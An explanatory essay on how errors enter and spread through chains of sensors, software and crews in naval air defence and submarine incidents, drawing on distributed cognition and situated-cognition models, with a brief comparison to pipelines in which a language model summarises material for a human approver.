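# Locating errors when perception is split between machines and human crews

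## How sensor signals become a decision to fire

Air defence means detecting and identifying aircraft and missiles and, where necessary, shooting them down. On a modern warship, the officer who orders the shot seldom sees the target. Radar detects it, software tracks its movements, operators work out what it probably is and tell their superiors, and the captain acts on what they report. This arrangement lets a crew defend itself against missiles that arrive within minutes, but it also allows the crew to fire on the wrong aircraft. The US cruiser Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in 2024. Researchers who treat the people and instruments in such a chain as one system call their approach distributed cognition.

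In an ordinary case, a US Navy fighter is flying back to its aircraft carrier at night. The crew of a nearby cruiser, which guards the carrier against air attack, must establish whether the approaching object is that fighter or an enemy missile. The cruiser carries Aegis, the Navy's system for linking a ship's radar, computers and weapons. After the first radar echo, information passes through six stages, and some of it is lost at each: detection, the creation of a track, identification, display, spoken report and the captain's decision.

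### From echo to track

The ship's radar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the object's distance, and the direction of the beam gives its bearing and height. A signal processor keeps the echoes that look like a real object and rejects the rest. The result is the object's position and very little else about it. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), the official US inquiry into the Vincennes case, found that the ship's radar operators could not judge a contact's size from any angle. Nobody later in the process can recover an echo that the processor has rejected, or notice an object in a sector that the radar was not covering. On the Gettysburg, for example, a helicopter landing required the crew to reduce radar coverage until shortly before the ship fired, according to *How USS Gettysburg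 Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a report by the defence news site TWZ.

The ship's computer then joins successive detections into a track, the software's record of one object, with a number, position, course, speed and altitude. The software must match each new echo to the object that produced the previous one, which becomes harder when aircraft fly close together or cross paths. The crew works with tracks from then on, and an operator who reads a course and speed off a console cannot easily tell whether they describe one aircraft or a mixture of two.

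Track numbers bring a further difficulty because ships share them over a data link, a radio network through which ships and aircraft exchange tracks and their own positions. Link 16 is the relevant link for the returning fighter; Vincennes used the older Link 11. If two ships have numbered the same object separately, one number is dropped and can be reassigned to another object. Fogarty found that the airliner Vincennes shot down was first track 4474 and then 4131. About five minutes after the first report, 4474 belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles from the ship. An operator who looks up a number he heard a few minutes earlier can therefore get accurate data about the wrong aircraft.

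### Friend, foe or unknown

An aircraft's position and speed do not reveal whose it is. To find out, the crew relies heavily on IFF (identification friend or foe). The ship transmits a coded radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. The query and reply travel on their own frequencies, commonly 1030 and 1090 megahertz according to RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe*. Because the reply is a separate signal from the radar echo, a person or a program has to attach it to the right track.

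The queries come in several modes. Civil airliners and military aircraft both answer Mode 3, which air traffic controllers use, and Mode C, which reports altitude. Modes 1 and 2 are for military use but are not encrypted. *Modes Of Operation*, a Navy training text, explains that the reply in Modes 1, 2 and 3 is a four-digit code that the user dials into the transponder by hand. The reply therefore shows only which code somebody has set. It does not show which mode it belongs to, so the ship's equipment sorts replies according to the query it has just sent. Mode 4 and its successor, Mode 5, are encrypted and exclusively military.

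A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because it may also come from an airliner, a broken transponder or a fault in the ship's own receiver. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a 2014 assessment by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, describes Mode 5 as a means of identifying friendly platforms that carry a transponder. Identifying enemies and neutrals would require other techniques as well.

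Operators can also assign a reply to the wrong aircraft. On Vincennes, an operator attached a military Mode 2 reply to the airliner that had just taken off, although the signal most likely came from a fighter on the ground at the same airfield, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described how this could have happened in his endorsement of Fogarty's report. The operator's IFF unit accepted replies from a set range, which did not follow the selected aircraft unless the operator moved it by hand.

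Identification combines this evidence to label the track, for example as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. In an edition of their air defence doctrine that predates April 2023, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish two methods. Positive identification uses physical evidence, such as an IFF reply, a sighting or a position the aircraft reports over a data link. Procedural identification uses behaviour. An aircraft that keeps to the agreed route, altitude and timing counts as friendly, while one that breaks the rules may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. Our returning fighter could pass either test, but it could also fail both if its IFF replies did not register and a change of plan had put it somewhere the cruiser's crew did not expect.

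Software can apply the label without a person. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that automatic identification, which Aegis ships and the land-based Patriot missile system have, saves work and time when the sky is crowded. They also warn that it can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or accidentally protecting the enemy. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair* (2019) urges "great caution" with autonomous identification in defensive operations. People still have much to do even on an Aegis ship. Crowe wrote in endorsing Fogarty that the system was never supposed to recognise types of aircraft and that this judgement belonged to the crew.

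The reason for the label is lost at this stage. "Unknown" may mean that the aircraft did not answer, that its answer was not matched to the track, or that the receiver had failed. TWZ reports that the watch team on the Gettysburg did not know that the IFF system was not working. A correct identification can also fail to reach other ships. DOT&E found in joint trials in 2013 that some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identities directly over Link 16, because the armed services had not all adopted the same version of the message standard. One crew could therefore have a fighter labeled as a friend while another still had it labeled as unknown.

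### Inside the combat information centre

The tracks appear in the combat information centre, the room where operators read sensor displays, exchange reports and advise the captain. Titles vary between ships and periods, but the division of labour is fairly stable:

- Air detector-trackers follow individual contacts. A tracking supervisor oversees them and, according to the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, is responsible for the accuracy of contact information.
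- An identification supervisor or operator queries contacts with IFF and proposes an identity.
- A tactical information coordinator looks after the shared picture of tracks, and an anti-air warfare coordinator directs the defence against aircraft.
- The tactical action officer manages the flow of information to the captain. Okerman (2019), in *This is the TAO…*, a Navy account of the post on a carrier, gives its primary job as the self-defence of the ship.

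These people look at different displays. Fogarty explains that on Vincennes, an operator who selected a track on a console could read its number, identity, course, speed, altitude, range and IFF replies. The captain and senior officers mainly watched four large screens, each 42 inches square, which showed a track as a symbol with a line for its speed and direction. An operator could attach a label of up to 24 characters, but the label looked the same whether it was based on a solid identification or a guess. The large screens could not show live altitude, so to learn whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, somebody had to select it on a console and compare readings over time. The senior officers therefore had the overall situation in front of them, while much of the detail that could be checked was on their subordinates' consoles.

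Crews have to bridge that gap by talking. U.S. Navy training material assigns different kinds of information to separate voice circuits, such as one for long-range air search and another that connects the consoles. This separation can break down under pressure. On the Vincennes, operators from other stations also used the circuit meant for the warfare coordinators, and Fogarty found it so busy that information was hard to get across. Operators knew the standard calling procedures but did not always use them. One recalled reporting, without giving a track number, that "the contact" was losing altitude.

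Spoken reports also tend to leave out where a reading came from and when it was taken. The listener may then struggle to tell whether three people reporting the same thing each observed it, or whether two are repeating what the third said. Crowe met this problem when he reviewed Fogarty's evidence. Three other members of the watch supported a false report that the airliner was descending, but it was unclear whether they had reached that view independently.

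The final step is the commander's decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff separate the authority to identify a track, the authority to commit forces against it (for example, by assigning a missile unit to follow it) and the authority to engage it. One person may hold more than one of these authorities, but the decisions remain distinct. In practice, the captain receives a label, a few numbers and a recommendation, and has little time to check the data behind them. According to Fogarty, the Vincennes captain decided to fire roughly three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, while also directing a gun battle against small boats.

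The last technical check before launch is a Mode 5 query that the Navy calls a lethal interrogation, which a transponder should answer even when it is on standby. This could be our fighter's last chance to be recognized as friendly. After the 2013 trials, DOT&E concluded that the use of this query needed to improve on both Patriot and Aegis.

### Four questions inside the word "error"

Suppose the cruiser fires. The fighter's transponder had answered correctly, but the ship's software did not attach the reply to the track. An operator labelled the track unknown. The anti-air warfare coordinator, who believed all the carrier's aircraft had landed, reported a probable missile, and the captain accepted the report. The question "Where was the error?" has at least four answers, depending on what the person asking wants to know.

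An error's entry point is the stage at which it made the picture depart from ground truth (what was actually there, as the best records later establish it). Here the first entry point is the failure to match the reply. The coordinator's false belief about the landings had a separate origin, and repairing the software would not have removed it. An incident can thus have several entry points, and a search that stops at the earliest will miss the others.

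The fault propagated in two steps. The missing reply led to the label "unknown", and that label, combined with the mistaken belief, led to the judgment that the aircraft was probably a missile. Each step made the claim more definite without adding any evidence about the aircraft.

A recovery point is a stage after the fault at which someone could have corrected it with the information available. The fighter might have been sending its own position over Link 16, or the coordinator could have asked the carrier whether any aircraft were still out. Each counts as a recovery point only if the communications it relied on were working that night.

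The fault entered through software, but that does not determine who is responsible for the outcome. Responsibility might lie with whoever left a known defect unrepaired, the commander who planned the mission around it, or the captain who fired.

The Gettysburg inquiry shows how easily the four can be confused. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the fighters had been tagged "unknown", observers on the cruiser believed that every friendly aircraft was back on board, and the crew wrongly expected IFF and Link 16 to be working. After the first report of the engagement, almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire. The false beliefs bear on how the picture went wrong, while the missing order bears on recovery, at least for any aircraft not yet hit. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025)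 instead emphasizes too little joint training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning subordinates who speak up and correct a mistake. Those conditions help explain why nobody caught the fault, but not at which stage it arose.

The American reviews of 1988 and 2024 differ over how far each captain should have recognized that the picture he received was false. Crowe, endorsing Fogarty, held that a captain must rely on subordinates in combat and that errors did not necessarily imply culpability. TWZ reports that the Gettysburg investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given the "totality of information available" to him, but added that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented it. Reconstructing the data cannot by itself settle that disagreement.

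### The same stages when a model summarises for a person

A human-AI pipeline is a sequence of steps in which AI systems and people each interpret the previous step's output. In a simple version, a language model summarises sensor data or documents, and a person reads the summary and approves or refuses an action. The six stages apply to this kind of pipeline as follows.

| Stage | On the cruiser | In the pipeline |
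|---|---|---|
| Detection | The radar processor keeps some echoes and rejects others | A search or filter selects the readings or documents that reach the model |
| Track | Software joins echoes into one numbered object | The model groups passages that appear to concern the same person, object or event |
| Identification | An operator or program labels the track | The model classifies the case, for instance as a threat or as routine |
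| Display | A symbol and a short tag stand for the track | A summary stands for the source material |
| Spoken report | A coordinator describes the contact to the captain | The model, or a second model, recommends an action |
| Decision | The captain fires or holds fire | The person approves or refuses |

The comparison has limits. On a ship, different people and machines perform the middle stages and leave partly separate traces, such as recorded radar data and console actions. A single model may group, classify, summarise and recommend in one pass, which can make it harder to find where an error entered. But the person approving the action can often open the original documents, whereas the captain of a cruiser cannot see a distant fighter in the dark. Access to the documents helps only if that person has time to read them and some reason to doubt the summary.

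Air defence raises concern about that last condition. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined four involved in shooting down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that operators moved from active control to passive supervision as machines took over more tasks. They consider human control meaningful only when operators understand how the system reaches its conclusions and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and can scrutinise the machine's output. A person who sees only a summary and an approve button may meet none of these conditions, even though the procedure formally leaves the decision to that person.

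## Distributed cognition and the tracing of information from sensor to commander

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, developed the theory of distributed cognition by watching crews at work. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he traces the book to November 1980, when he spent most of a day on the navigation bridge of a US Navy ship he had boarded to study its steam plant operators. Hutchins studied how a whole team and its equipment hold and use information, as psychologists usually do for one person. This has a practical advantage, because a researcher cannot look inside a navigator's head but can read the number in the log, hear it over the telephone and measure the line on the chart.

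Hutchins calls what such a team does computation, which he defines as "the creation, transformation, and propagation of representational states" (quoted in Blomberg, *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*). A representational state is whatever carries the information at a given moment, such as a compass reading, a spoken number or a pencil line.

### One position fix

A ship entering or leaving harbour has to know its position almost continuously. On the USS Palau, the helicopter transport in Hutchins's book, a team of up to ten people worked it out about every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe the cycle, which starts when a crew member announces the moment over the intercom:

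1. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, sight landmarks that the team has chosen beforehand. Each uses an alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale. The direction of a landmark becomes the position of a hairline on that scale.
2. The bearing taker reads the scale and speaks the number into the intercom.
3. A recorder on the bridge writes the number in a log and repeats it aloud. The information now exists in a form that will last.
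4. The plotter sets the number on a hoey, a tool like a protractor, and draws a line on the chart through the landmark. The number has become a direction again.
5. Three such lines cross to form a small triangle, which marks the ship's position.

Hutchins points out, in a passage Blomberg quotes, that each of these steps is trivial for the person who performs it. Together they produce something no member of the team could produce alone at that pace. The bearing takers can see the landmarks, but the plotter works out where the ship is from the numbers they report.

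The arrangement also helps the team catch mistakes. Suppose a bearing taker reads 047 degrees and says 074. If the landmark is three nautical miles away, the plotter's line will miss the ship's true position by 3 × sin 27°, or about 1.4 nautical miles. Two lines would not reveal the error, because any two lines that are not parallel cross somewhere, and the plotter would take that false position as the ship's. A third line would form a conspicuously large triangle with the other two, so the plotter could see that the bearings disagree, though not which one is wrong.

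In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed navigation teams on several ships and recorded some of them on audio and video tape. The teams made surprisingly many errors but detected and corrected virtually all of them, so the finished positions gave little sign of how many there had been. According to Seifert and Hutchins, detecting an error requires access to it or to some sign of it, knowledge of what the result should look like, spare attention, and a suitable perspective. Navy careers happen to bring access and knowledge together. Sailors begin with simple jobs such as taking bearings and later move on to plotting, so the person who receives a bad bearing has usually taken bearings and can guess what went wrong. Attention is less dependable, because under a heavy workload people make more mistakes and have less time to notice those of others.

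Differences in perspective among crew members produce errors that are hard to blame on any one of them. A bearing taker may see a bearing as just three digits on a scale, and can report 074 without picturing where that would put the landmark. He knows enough to recognise the mistake, but his job gives him little reason to think about it, so the error gets past the first person who could have caught it. Although the compass was working and the bearing taker was competent, Seifert and Hutchins propose changing the compass to show the full 360 degrees instead of a small part of the circle, which would remind him that the number is a direction.

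The sociologist Bruno Latour, writing in the Keller and Bazerman symposium, objected that Hutchins starts the process too late. Hutchins treats the landmarks as part of the world, but engineers and cartographers had placed some of them on the shore so that ships could match them to a chart. An error in the chart would therefore enter the process before the ship's crew had done anything, as would a wrongly set IFF code.

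### How a cockpit remembers

Hutchins applied the same approach to airliners. As a jet slows for landing, its pilots must change the shape of its wings by extending panels called slats and flaps. Each wing shape has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins follows these speeds through the cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80. Roughly half an hour before landing, one pilot reads the aircraft's weight off a panel and picks the matching card from a booklet. For 122,000 pounds, the card gives 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted and 128 knots for landing with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilot reads the speeds aloud, and both pilots slide small markers called speed bugs to those speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. During the busy approach, they extend the next stage of flap as the needle nears the next marker, so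 they do not have to recall the numbers.

Speed bugs, the markers on an airspeed dial, replace the task of remembering a number with the easier one of seeing whether a needle is close to a marker. Hutchins disagrees with the common description of them as a memory aid, because they do not improve either pilot's memory. In his view, the whole arrangement of pilots, cards and dials remembers the speeds.

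The same speeds appear on the card, on both dials, in what the pilots say to each other and in their memories. Comparing these copies will expose a marker that a pilot has put in the wrong place. But if the pilot picked the wrong card, all the copies would agree on the wrong speeds. To find the mistake, the crew would have to compare the weight printed on the card with the weight on the panel a few inches above it, or notice that the speeds looked odd. Admiral Crowe had faced the same problem when members of the Vincennes crew agreed with each other.

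### The Dynamic Model of Situated Cognition

Hutchins mainly explains how teams succeed. Nita Miller of the Naval Postgraduate School and Lawrence Shattuck of the US Military Academy wanted to find out when and why a crew's understanding departs from reality. Miller and Shattuck (2004), in *A Process Model of Situated Cognition in Military Command and Control*, noted that engineers tend to compare the world with what the sensors detect, while psychologists compare it with what the operator believes. Neither comparison shows how the operator came to believe it. Their Dynamic Model of Situated Cognition puts machines and people into one sequence of six stages, which they draw as ovals:

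1. **Ground truth** is everything in the environment. It contains no error by definition, although outside a simulation nobody can measure it perfectly.
2. **Data sensed** are what the sensors detect. Sensors may be too few or too insensitive, they may break down, and an enemy may deceive them.
3. **Data displayed** are what the decision maker's workstation presents. Designers and users both filter the display to keep it readable, and the user may not realise what the filters have removed.
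4. **Data perceived** are what the decision maker notices, whether on the screen or in what colleagues report.
5. **Comprehension** is the meaning the decision maker gives to those data, for example that two contacts are operating together.
6. **Projection** is what the decision maker expects to happen next.

The first three stages are technological and the last three are human. Each stage limits the ones after it, so an operator who relies on the display cannot know more than the sensors have detected. A small sample of data can still support an accurate picture if it contains the right information.

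Three "lenses" affect the human stages. Lens A, between display and perception, directs attention to some of the data. Lens B, between perception and comprehension, influences how a person organises what they have noticed. Lens C, between comprehension and projection, influences how they predict what will happen next. All three consist of the local situation, current orders, general doctrine and past experience. A later version of the model adds personal traits, temporary states and social factors. An officer who has heard all week that the danger comes from Iran may watch Iranian aircraft more closely (lens A), read an Iraqi aircraft's turn as routine (lens B) and expect it to fly past (lens C).

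Information also moves backwards through feedback loops. A commander who suspects a threat may send a sensor to look at it, which changes the data sensed. If he turns the ship, he changes ground truth. An operator who adjusts a screen changes what he will perceive next, and the outcome of a battle adds to the experience in his lenses. Each loop can correct old errors or introduce new ones.

Miller and Shattuck, in *Applying a Dynamic Model of Situated Cognition to the Investigation of Mishaps*, distinguish two ways this sequence fails. False data can pass from one stage to the next, or true data can fail to pass. A false range can appear in a recording, and an investigator may be able to follow it back to its source. A true report that nobody took in may leave no lasting trace, and an investigator will then notice the gap only by knowing what should have been there.

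The method for finding either kind is process tracing. Miller and Shattuck take it from the psychologist David Woods, who described it in 1993 as mapping how an incident unfolded, which cues were available, which ones people noticed and how they interpreted them. The investigator reconstructs the contents of all six stages of the model at successive moments and looks for the first mismatch.

In *A Process Tracing Approach to the Investigation of Situated Cognition*, Shattuck and Miller (2004) studied four soldiers in a simulated army command post. The soldiers trained for two weeks and then fought six 90-minute sessions against officers who played the enemy. The researchers recorded all eight computer screens and the voice traffic, searched the system's database and monitored heart rates. At intervals they asked the soldiers to sketch the battlefield as they understood it and as they expected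 it to look in 30 minutes, and they held interviews afterward.

The software produced 9,600 alerts in one session. The soldiers had set their screens to filter out the vast majority, and they sometimes never saw important data that the sensors had detected. One soldier shifted his attention 60 times in 16 minutes, which suggested to the researchers that he was processing the information rather shallowly. The trial showed that investigators can assemble a detailed chronology across machines and people when they have prepared the recordings in advance. Shattuck and Miller did not report comparing their method with another, or checking whether a second team of analysts would assign the same errors to the same stages. Investigators of real accidents also lack sketches drawn at the time.

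### The Greeneville and the Ehime Maru

On 9 February 2001, the US submarine Greeneville was giving civilian guests a seven-hour cruise off Oahu, Hawaii. To demonstrate an emergency surfacing, the crew blew the water out of the ballast tanks, and the submarine rose rapidly into the Ehime Maru, a Japanese vessel with 35 crew, instructors and students aboard. The ship sank in less than ten minutes. Rescuers saved 26 people, and the other nine were presumed dead. Miller and Shattuck used their model to trace the collision, working from the Navy's executive summary.

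Before a submarine surfaces, its crew must make sure that no ship is overhead or approaching. Passive sonar, which only listens, gives a ship's direction but does not directly give its distance. A slow ship nearby and a fast one far away can produce the same series of bearings. The crew uses target motion analysis, which compares how the bearing changes on two or more straight stretches, or legs, of the submarine's own course. The rules required two good legs of about three minutes on every contact before the submarine rose to periscope depth. The officer of the deck, who directed the submarine's movements, also had to hold a briefing with the watch and get the captain's permission.

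The submarine was 30 minutes behind schedule and had less than an hour to reach a set location. The captain shortened these procedures and gave orders that created what Miller and Shattuck call an artificial sense of urgency. In their terms, his haste weakened the human stages by distorting the lenses of everyone in the control room. It also weakened the technological stages by reducing the quality of the data, because a sonar crew cannot calculate ranges as reliably without full legs.

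A second problem was that a control room display, which repeated sonar data for the analysis of surface contacts, was already broken. Miller and Shattuck use it as their example of true data that was not passed on. The sonar had detected the approaching Ehime Maru, but the broken display could not show its closing rate. Their own account contradicts their conclusion that this information could not reach the rest of the system. The fire control technician, who calculated the courses and ranges of contacts, had an updated solution on his workstation that showed the Ehime Maru closing at 4,000 yards. The broken display kept the information from the officers who would have looked at it, but not from everyone in the control room. Because crew members look at different displays, an investigator has to ask who could see what.

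Shortly before the ascent, the sonar technician announced a new contact, the third in the area. Neither the captain nor the officer of the deck recognised that this was a new ship. The information had passed from the environment through the sonar to a screen and then into speech, but it was lost at the next stage, the two officers' perception. The captain announced that he had a good feel for the contact picture and ordered the submarine up. He had walked briefly through the sonar room twice and looked at the fire control displays once. The officer of the deck skipped the briefing at which the sonar technician could have repeated the report.

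The fire control technician did learn of the new contact, but it distracted him. He hurried to analyse all three ships, concentrated on the new one and overlooked the 4,000-yard solution for the Ehime Maru. When he heard that the captain was satisfied with the picture, he assumed that this covered every contact and did not speak up. He had better data than the captain, but he treated the captain's confidence as evidence even though it rested on very little.

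The crew still had a chance to recover at periscope depth. The officer of the deck began to search the surface, but the captain interrupted him and made a short search of his own. Both reported seeing no ships nearby. Meanwhile, the technician had returned to his calculations and correctly found that the Ehime Maru was dangerously close. This contradicted the periscope reports, so he doubted his result and changed the range by hand from 4,000 to 9,000 yards, about the distance to the visible horizon, which would explain why nobody had seen the ship.

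The fire control system then calculated that the Ehime Maru was moving at an impossible 99 knots. Increasing a ship's estimated range without changing its bearings generally raises its calculated speed, so the figure was a sign that the new range was wrong. The large triangle on the Palau's chart was a similar sign of error. The plotter's job requires him to look at the triangle, but nobody on the Greeneville acted on the 99 knots. The submarine dived to 400 feet and began its ascent.

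The trace shows that the correct range existed in the control room and that a technician replaced it. An account that began with the captain's belief that the sea was clear, or that examined only the sonar, would miss this. The technician's reason is less certain. Miller and Shattuck attribute his doubt to a lens distorted by the officers' statements, which is plausible. But two qualified officers had just looked through a periscope and seen nothing, and believing them over a hurried calculation was not obviously unreasonable. His larger mistake was to overwrite the range instead of reporting the disagreement. If he had left 4,000 yards on the system and told the captain that it conflicted with the periscope search, someone could have looked again.

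### The attack on USS Stark

Miller and Shattuck first used the model on the attack on the US frigate Stark, whose crew failed to recognise a threat. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the ship in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 of the crew. Miller and Shattuck reconstructed the contents of the model at five moments, the last at 21:10, when the ship was already on fire. In the first four reconstructions, the information stopped at different places.

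| Time | What happened | How far the information got |
|---|---|---|
| 19:55 | An American radar aircraft tracked the Mirage about 200 miles from the Stark and automatically labelled it friendly | The crew saw the track and the label and found nothing unusual |
| 20:58 | The Mirage turned towards the Stark and accelerated | The crew noticed but did not take the turn as hostile |
| 21:05 | The Mirage turned directly towards the ship | The displays showed the turn, but the crew did not notice it |
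| 21:07 to 21:09 | The Mirage fired both missiles, the first from 22.5 nautical miles | The sensors missed the first launch and may have been unable to detect it; a lookout saw a missile, but his report did not reach the combat information centre before it hit |

The first missile was already in the air when the tactical action officer noticed the aircraft's course at 21:08 and ordered a radio warning. Several conditions had made an earlier reaction less likely. Bad weather had cut the ship's own radar range from 100 to 70 miles, so the crew depended on the radar aircraft. An operator had silenced the audible alarms on the receiver that detects threatening radar signals. The combat information centre was three people short at important times.

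This case supports the idea of a lens better than the Greeneville does. With hindsight, an analyst can explain any missed signal by saying that the operator's lens was skewed, so the explanation carries some weight only if there is separate evidence of what the operator expected. There is some such evidence here. Naval commanders had warned the ship that the greatest threat came from Iraqi aircraft firing at unidentified radar contacts, and further advisories arrived on 14 and 16 May. However, the tactical action officer had missed two intelligence briefings and later stated that he had not expected an Iraqi attack. This suggests making sure that the officer on watch has heard the warnings, whereas a crew that had simply never seen the aircraft turn would have needed a different display.

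### What other methods would find on the Greeneville

Tracing information does little to explain why the Navy sent the Greeneville to sea with a broken display and a tight schedule of demonstrations. Other methods of accident analysis cover such conditions more fully. Applying four of them to the Greeneville would reveal something different each time.

The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model describes a complex system as a series of defences, each with holes. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures by people at the scene, and others are latent conditions that may have existed for a long time. On the Greeneville, the defences included the two legs of target motion analysis, the briefing, the periscope search and the willingness of subordinates to speak up. The broken display was a latent condition. The model is useful for seeing how many safeguards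 failed, but picturing them as separate slices can mislead here. They were less independent than they appeared, because the captain's hurry weakened the analysis, the briefing and the search at once.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed for aviation accidents, turns Reason's idea into a set of categories. An investigator sorts the findings into unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. The overwritten range would be an error and the shortened procedures a violation, both under unsafe acts. Time pressure and the broken display would be preconditions. The captain is harder to place because he was both operating the submarine and supervising the others who operated it. Investigators can use the categories to compare hundreds of accidents and see, for instance, how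 often crews fail to speak up. However, the categories do not preserve the order of events, which matters here because the technician changed the range in response to the periscope reports.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. Her method starts from a safety constraint, in this case that a submarine must not surface beneath another vessel. The analyst then maps who was supposed to enforce the constraint, what instructions they could give, what feedback they received and what they believed about the situation. The captain believed that no ship was near, and the feedback that could have corrected him depended on a display that was not working and a technician who did not speak up. The procedure was also weak, because the crew needed the captain's permission to go to periscope depth, but he had cut the checks short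 himself and nobody else in the control room had the authority to insist on them. The analyst would then examine the officials who approved the visitor cruise and accepted the faulty equipment. This method therefore suggests more places to intervene than the trace does, but the analyst would still need something like the trace to learn that the correct range had been on a screen.

Distributed situation awareness, a theory that Neville Stanton and colleagues developed in Britain, is closest to Hutchins's. It treats awareness of a situation as spread across a whole system of people and equipment. Team members can have different pictures of the situation as long as these are compatible and each member passes on the right piece at the right time. Miller and Shattuck fault the captain for not checking that he and his contact team had a common understanding of the ships around them. On Stanton's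 theory, the captain needed only one item of what the technician knew, that a ship was closing at 4,000 yards, and the failure was that nobody told him.

These findings are mostly compatible, but they lead to different repairs. If the Navy relied only on the trace, it might fix the display and prevent technicians from overwriting a range without leaving a record, whereas Leveson's method might lead it to give another officer the power to stop an ascent. The trace is the better starting point for locating an error because it shows who had which information and when. It is not enough on its own, since it can show that a check was missing without explaining why the organisation let a captain omit it.

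### Objections to the stages

Miller and Shattuck describe the data at each technological stage as a subset of the data before it, and the data perceived as a smaller subset still. This description fits information that is lost along the way, but software and people also add information, which an analyst who looks only for losses can easily overlook. The range of 9,000 yards matched neither the contact's true range nor the sonar data. On the Stark, software labeled the Mirage friendly, perhaps because the United States was siding with Iraq, although no sensor had measured whether it was. Miller and Shattuck mention the label in their description of ground truth, which cannot contain error, and they place the first serious distortion in the crew's comprehension. If the label misrepresented the danger, the error entered earlier, when the software attached the label.

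The model can still be used despite this problem. It already allows for deceived sensors, colleagues who pass on their own interpretations and operators who alter a display. An investigator who drops the subset rule can ask at every stage what has gone missing and what has appeared without a source in the stage before. The second question is particularly important when software assigns identities, as it can on an Aegis ship, and when a language model writes a summary, because the summary can include a statement that is in none of the documents.

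Another objection is that numbered stages suggest a straight line from the sensor to the decision. Miller and Shattuck accept that a linear reading is "far from accurate" and point to their feedback loops. The Greeneville analysis depends on these loops, since a projection changed the environment when the submarine rose to periscope depth, and the technician's comprehension changed the display when he overwrote the range. The loops are a less convincing answer for teams, because the diagram follows one decision maker and represents everyone else by three small figures beside the first lens. On the Greeneville, the technician perceived the captain's conclusion that the sea was clear, and it altered his own conclusion. To show this, an analyst would have to draw a separate sequence for each person and connect the sequences at every spoken report. That would take more work, but it would also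 show when two people were relying on the same source.

The most basic objection is to the language of distributed cognition. Blomberg notes that Hutchins attributes perception, memory, the detection of errors and even confirmation bias to the navigation team as a whole, and means this literally. Some philosophers accept that a team with instruments can compute but see no benefit in saying that it thinks. Blomberg separates the claims that Hutchins runs together. One can agree that a team creates, transforms and passes on representations without agreeing that it is an agent with a mind. Process tracing needs only the weaker claim, because an investigator can follow a range from the sonar to a screen to a spoken report without deciding whether the submarine perceived anything.

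A sentence such as "the system failed to notice" can be accurate and still hide what particular people did. Baggs and Steffensen (2024), in *The Ecological Social Psychology of Aviation Disasters*, analyse three airline crashes, including that of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 in 1972. The crew were approaching Miami when a landing-gear light failed to come on. While all three worked on the problem, the autopilot disengaged without their noticing, and the aircraft began to sink. A warning chimed once at the flight engineer's station, but the engineer had gone below to look at the landing gear. The captain and first officer did not notice the sound, and the aircraft crashed in the Everglades. Baggs and Steffensen write that "the cockpit failed to notice its loss of altitude". This is a fair summary, because the failure depended on where the chime was, how often it sounded and where each person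 was. But the official inquiry also found that the captain had failed to make sure that someone was monitoring the flight, a decision that the summary leaves out.

Baggs and Steffensen's account of the 1977 Tenerife disaster gives more weight to individual choice. A KLM airliner began its take-off while a Pan Am airliner was still on the runway, and 583 people died. Fog hid the aircraft from each other, the airport had no ground radar, and two simultaneous radio messages interfered with each other. When the KLM captain first tried to take off, his first officer told him that they did not have clearance. The captain told him to ask for it, then began the take-off while the first officer was still reading the clearance back. The organisational theorist Karl Weick thought the crew had been too deferential to object again. Baggs and Steffensen suggest instead that the captain had heard the objection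 and overruled his crew by acting, and the recording is consistent with both readings. Weick's reading supports training junior officers to persist, but if the captain simply overruled them, persistence might have achieved little.

The third crash shows that a detailed description of the system can also make an individual's mistake easier to understand. In 2015, one engine of TransAsia Flight 235 lost power shortly after take-off from Taipei, and the captain shut down the other one. The display had identified the failed engine by number. Baggs and Steffensen point out that the captain could not see the engines and had to choose between two nearly identical levers, one on the left and one on the right. The cockpit's design made his mistake easy to make, and the crew skipped the procedure for confirming which engine had failed, during which they could have discovered it.

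A statement about the whole system is therefore useful if the analyst can replace it with statements about people and equipment. "The control room failed to perceive the Ehime Maru" is acceptable shorthand for a broken display, an unheeded report, a hurried search and a range that a technician changed by hand. The shorthand doesn't settle how much blame each person deserves, and it becomes misleading when nobody can spell it out or when someone uses it to avoid mentioning that the captain interrupted the search.

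## How errors combine when one detector feeds another

Process tracing reconstructs a single event, while probability theory can estimate how often the same arrangement of machines and people would go wrong over many events, and how much another check would help. The usual tool is signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s and treats each stage as a detector that decides, from partly random evidence, whether a signal is present.

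Suppose the signal is an incoming missile. Reporting a real missile is a hit, overlooking one is a miss, and reporting a harmless object as a missile is a false alarm. A detector's hit rate is the share of missiles it reports, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless objects it reports as missiles.

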